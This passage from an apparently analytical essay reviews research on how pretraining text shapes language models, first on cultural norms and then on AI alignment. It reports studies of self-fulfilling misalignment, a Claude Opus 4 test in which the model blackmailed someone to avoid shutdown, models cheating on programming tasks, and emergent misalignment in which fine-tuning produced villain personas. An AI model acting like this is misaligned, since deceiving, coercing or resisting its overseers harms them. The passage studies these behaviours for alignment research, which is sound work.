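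The models predicted fairly well which societies object to kissing and flirting, but did poorly for talking or reading a newspaper. They were more accurate for behaviours where people more often chose "vulgar" as the problem, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss differences over vulgar behaviour more explicitly in writing.

That would make sense if models learn a norm better from text that states it than from text that silently follows it. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, whereas hardly anyone writes down when a person may read a newspaper. But the researchers did not search any corpus, and they tested only 15 behaviours. Their other results also have competing explanations. Errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of that trend disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how unusual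 each society's norms are and how widely its ratings vary. The models may also know more than these prompts brought out. Asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, though it didn't always make the differences more accurate.

### Counting dishes and clothes

Of these studies of norms and moral concepts, only Hämmerl's reports the amount of training text, in gigabytes per language. Actual counts exist for a related subject, food and clothing. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures and traced the dishes and garments mentioned to Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus.

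A document that mentions both kimonos and Japan may be mainly about somewhere else. The researchers therefore measured how much a document concentrates on one culture:

log₂ [mentions of the culture / (mentions of all other cultures + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A document counted as evidence if this value was at least 0 and the two terms were close enough to fit into one training sequence. With a value between −1 and 0, the terms had to be within two sentences of each other. For each item, they then calculated what share of all documents mentioning it were evidence for a given culture. If one culture's share stood far above the others, they classified the item as memorized for that culture.

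Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorized items. When the model assigned one culture's items to another, as with kimonos for Korea, the items tended to come from a culture with more text on the topic (0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing).

Some of the first correlation comes from the method. If two cultures eat the same dish and one culture appears in ten times as many documents, that culture will usually appear in more of the documents about the dish, so the dish is more likely to be classified as memorized for that culture. The comparison with people's judgements is more independent of the method. For eight cultures, people born there said whether items were typical of their culture, and their answers agreed fairly well with the classification.

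Common words strongly affected what the model wrote. Items such as t-shirts and chicken, which it gave to at least half of the cultures, made up 91% of its answers on clothing and 79% on food. Nearly all of the garments in this group appeared over 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorized garments. Such answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a Japanese neighbour today is probably wearing a t-shirt.

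The counts work because a kimono has a name and is associated with a country, so "Japanese people wear kimonos" is much like a fact about Dante. These counts measure what people do rather than what they think others ought to do. Some norms, such as taking off one's shoes indoors or not kissing in public, are similar enough to count the same way. Researchers could count the passages in Dolma that name, endorse, follow or break such a norm in each country, and compare OLMo's estimates with the survey of 90 societies. This would directly test Eriksson's explanation, which predicts that explicit passages about kissing are more common than those about reading a newspaper, and that the model is most accurate where explicit passages are most common.

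## Pretraining on more text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI

AI systems that deceive or overpower people are common in science fiction and in AI safety papers. A base model that has learned from such text how an AI behaves might behave the same way when a prompt says it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models on different amounts of text about AI conduct. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it takes on a given persona.

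### Four models and 4,174 choices

The models had 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text in a shorter stage called midtraining. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or the model's own. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 from a textbook.

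For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, research papers and film summaries, and explained why the AI made its choice. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect extended to other situations.

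The first model trained on ordinary text. The second trained on the same text after a program removed documents that contained terms such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including a lot of technical writing about machine learning. The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which were about misaligned AI for one model and aligned AI for the other, and made up about 1% of the tokens. The table shows the percentage of the time each base model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

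| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (unfiltered) | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, and so would always picking the first option, because every question appeared in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so its 45% may partly reflect the lack of a clear preference between the actions, and the 51% doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions. However, guessing can't explain the drop to 9% and 6%, and the result on the textbook questions shows that the aligned documents also affected answers about situations they didn't describe.

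### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. With the prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on aligned documents did so on 9%. Without it, the figures were 35% and 13%. Post-training therefore reduced the difference between the two models, but most of it remained.

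Without the system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents did slightly worse after post-training than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in topics. Their documents and questions were about deception and seeking power, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about dangerous information and toxic language.

Adding the aligned documents modestly lowered the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, from 49% to 45%. Scores fell most on easy science questions and physical common sense, by 11 points each. Adding the documents only late in training lowered the average less, to 47%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, using about 20,000 GPU hours, so they couldn't measure how much these scores, or the rates of misaligned choices, vary by chance between runs.

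They also tested OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models that are similar in size to the 6.9-billion-parameter models but more capable, and that had not trained on these documents. Without a system prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action on 17% of the article questions and OLMo 3 on 15%. With the prompt, the rates were 8% and 13%. The aligned documents brought a weaker model to about the level that stronger models reached without them, so it is still unknown how much the documents would help a strong model.

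### Does more text have a larger effect?

Tice and colleagues also trained some models on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only in a short extra stage after it. The table compares all the versions on the article questions. The rates after post-training were measured with the system prompt.

| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Base model (%) | After post-training (%) |
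|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI | During midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned AI | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI | During midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AI | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 9.4 |

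For facts, accuracy rises with the number of documents, but here a tenth of the text had a larger effect on the base model when it came late. Late misaligned documents also raised the rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 60% when added during midtraining and to 68% when added afterwards. Only the misaligned documents spread throughout training had no effect on these questions.

Forgetting could explain why the last documents before a test have more effect, but it can't explain the whole pattern. One model saw misaligned documents throughout training, and another saw them only during midtraining, when both received the same synthetic mix. The first model had seen 5 billion tokens of misaligned documents before midtraining, yet it chose the misaligned action less often (50.8% against 67.2%). Its rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining,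 although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The results also don't fit a model that reproduces the proportions in its training text, as in the example of the clerks and porters. Suppose the ordinary text counts as 100 examples of AI conduct, 45 of them misaligned. The aligned documents would have to count as 400 more examples to lower the misalignment rate to 9% (45/500). Adding 400 misaligned examples instead should raise the rate to 89% (445/500), but the measured rate was 51%. Perhaps other influences make the base model more likely to choose the aligned option, such as the many texts about people in which honesty is the right answer.

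After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this resembles the 4chan experiment, in which toxic pretraining text made toxicity easier to suppress later. But the models trained on misaligned documents late did worse than the unfiltered one. Early exposure may mainly help a model recognise misconduct, while late exposure may mainly make misconduct more likely, but this is a guess based on three models, each trained once.

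A proper curve for norms would require adding several different amounts of text at the same stage, but Tice and colleagues tried only one amount at each stage. They found that rates usually settled early in midtraining, so a much smaller number of documents might have been enough. Each article question had about 2,800 documents of each kind, more than most facts in TriviaQA's long tail have, so we can learn little from the experiment about norms that are rare in text.

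### A norm or a familiar kind of answer?

A model could score well on this test without learning to behave well. It might instead have learned that when a text offers an AI two options, the AI takes the one that favours human control. That pattern would carry over to the textbook questions, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets draw on writing about AI safety.

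The wording of the options may help too. In the examples Tice and colleagues print, the misaligned option often includes a reason beginning with "since", while the aligned option often mentions a drawback with "even though" or "even if". The synthetic documents also explained the AI's choices, so the models may have learned from them to associate such phrases with one option or the other. Rewriting both options to include a reason and a drawback would test this.

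A LessWrong reader of an earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the questions and the documents. One reason was that the documents about specific dilemmas had worked far better than two sets of stories about good AI. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues had added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. In another, they used 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character with an invented name and told the model that it was that character.

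They replied that the stories contain much less about how the character should behave, perhaps a twentieth as much as the other documents, because most of the text is plot and scenery. If so, researchers should measure how often a norm appears by counting descriptions of conduct instead of tokens. Similarity could still be the cause, though, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that it may be the main one. Stories set far from AI laboratories, but with as many decisions per page as the synthetic documents, could separate the two explanations.

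The test does measure something related to misconduct. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on harmful advice, the models gave harmful answers to open-ended questions and also chose the misaligned option more often. But GPT-5.2 chose that option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A strong model can therefore easily tell which option is misaligned, so its answers show whether it can recognize misaligned behavior more than whether it tends to behave that way.

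Personality tests suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. The base model trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but hardly differed on five broader traits, such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

Another reader argued that training text is not the main danger, because power helps with almost any goal and a capable agent would therefore seek it whatever the text said about AI. Experiments with models of this size can't settle that, since the models are too weak to carry out plans for gaining power. Tice and colleagues describe their results as measuring tendencies rather than the ability to act on them.

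The study's questions are its main limitation as evidence about an assistant's ordinary harmlessness, because they test whether an AI would deceive its developers or resist being changed. Refusing to give a violent man his wife's address is a different problem, and the study doesn't report whether more text about well-behaved AI would make a model more likely to do so.

### The same documents in a stronger model

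In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers took 230,000 of Tice's documents of each kind, about 340 million tokens, and trained one copy of the model on the aligned documents, another on the misaligned ones and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, programming and similar tasks. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

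On Tice's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than Tice's models had, and all three chose the aligned option more often. They differed even less on the textbook questions.

In seven tests of conversation, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored about the same. The model trained on aligned documents was less willing to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the other did better on a set of difficult questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model given no documents, which OpenAI suggests may be because any text about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

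This is the best evidence that the effect on Tice's questions doesn't carry over reliably to realistic behavior. It is weaker evidence that pretraining text has no influence on such behavior, because the researchers used only one kind of document and added it late. They also used fewer tokens than Tice and colleagues, and probably a larger model.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The company now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* adds that the model's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tool use. A scaled-down version of that training reduced such misconduct only slightly in a smaller model.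 Post-training may therefore have left a habit from pretraining unchanged in situations it didn't cover. To show that text about evil AI caused the habit, researchers would have to retrain the model without that text, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports training models on stories about an aligned AI and documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. This reduced misconduct in the agentic tests by more than a factor of three, and such improvements could persist through later reinforcement learning. The result conflicts with Tice's finding that stories did little, but Kutasov and colleagues used stronger models and accompanied the stories with explicit explanations of the values.

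### A wider range of doses

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of amounts of text so far. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of documents about an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. In some documents, the dispatchers follow a charter that favours, for example, crews that have had fewer voyages that year. In others, they choose the cheapest crew.

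The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had first trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had first trained on the same amount of text about profit. The examples were identical, so the earlier documents must have determined what the model learned from them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had found the same kind of effect with documents about a model's intended values.

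The effect was easy to reverse. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model that had trained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time. The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Across the model sizes they compared, changing a small share of the examples made more difference than large changes in the number of midtraining tokens. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect at any amount tried, up to 50 million tokens.

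They also tested two rules of the charter that the later examples never demonstrated. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the rules without showing an AI applying them, so a researcher who counts these two kinds of document together would miss the difference.

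These experiments tested several doses, but not how common a norm must be in a whole pretraining corpus. The charter was new to the models and has little moral content, whereas the norm against hurting people already appears very often in a base model's pretraining data. Baines and colleagues also trained most versions only once.

### Why misconduct spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also advocated enslaving humans, a result they called emergent misalignment. The result is surprising because a model could fit the same examples by learning only to write insecure code.

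One explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model what villains are like. Strengthening a villain persona fits many kinds of harmful example at once, so it may require a smaller change to the model than learning one bad habit in isolation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training process and found no strong case in which a model fitted the harmful examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's activations before fine-tuning, including those of the base model, to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Both results fit the explanation, although a limited search can't rule out a way to learn the harmful examples without behaving badly elsewhere.

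Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace the persona back to its sources. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterward, 17 to 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. They searched the models' activations for features that had become stronger after fine-tuning. Strengthening one such feature in a well-behaved model with 27 billion parameters made 62% of its answers misaligned. Among a million web documents, those that activated the harmful features most strongly tended to be about villains, domination and harmful agents.

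But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Text about villains may give a model the material for a harmful persona without making the model adopt that persona as an assistant. The documents came from an open corpus used in place of the models' secret training data, and a short fine-tuning run is a poor substitute for including such text throughout pretraining. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about Tice's synthetic documents, because language models wrote those too. In Tice's study, only the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models tests the influence of text that people wrote.

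Pretraining on more text about aligned AI did not protect models against this kind of misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four of Tice's main models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others. Evidently, a model that starts with a low rate of misaligned choices is not harder to misalign through fine-tuning.

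The share of bad examples in pretraining may affect how far misconduct spreads later. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this in an artificial world where every task has a standard and a "misaligned" version. The models pretrained on a mixture of both, then trained on the standard versions, and finally on the misaligned version of a task in a narrow setting. For an easy task, the misaligned version spread to other settings in 15 to 18% of cases, regardless of its share of the pretraining data. For a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the change in the original setting rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the misaligned share rose from 32.5% to 100%. This is the closest result to a dose-response curve, but the tasks involve rearranging symbols, and the lowest misaligned share is far above the 1% that Tice and colleagues added.

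Measurements of emergent misalignment can also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. But the good and bad examples differed in length, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths equal.
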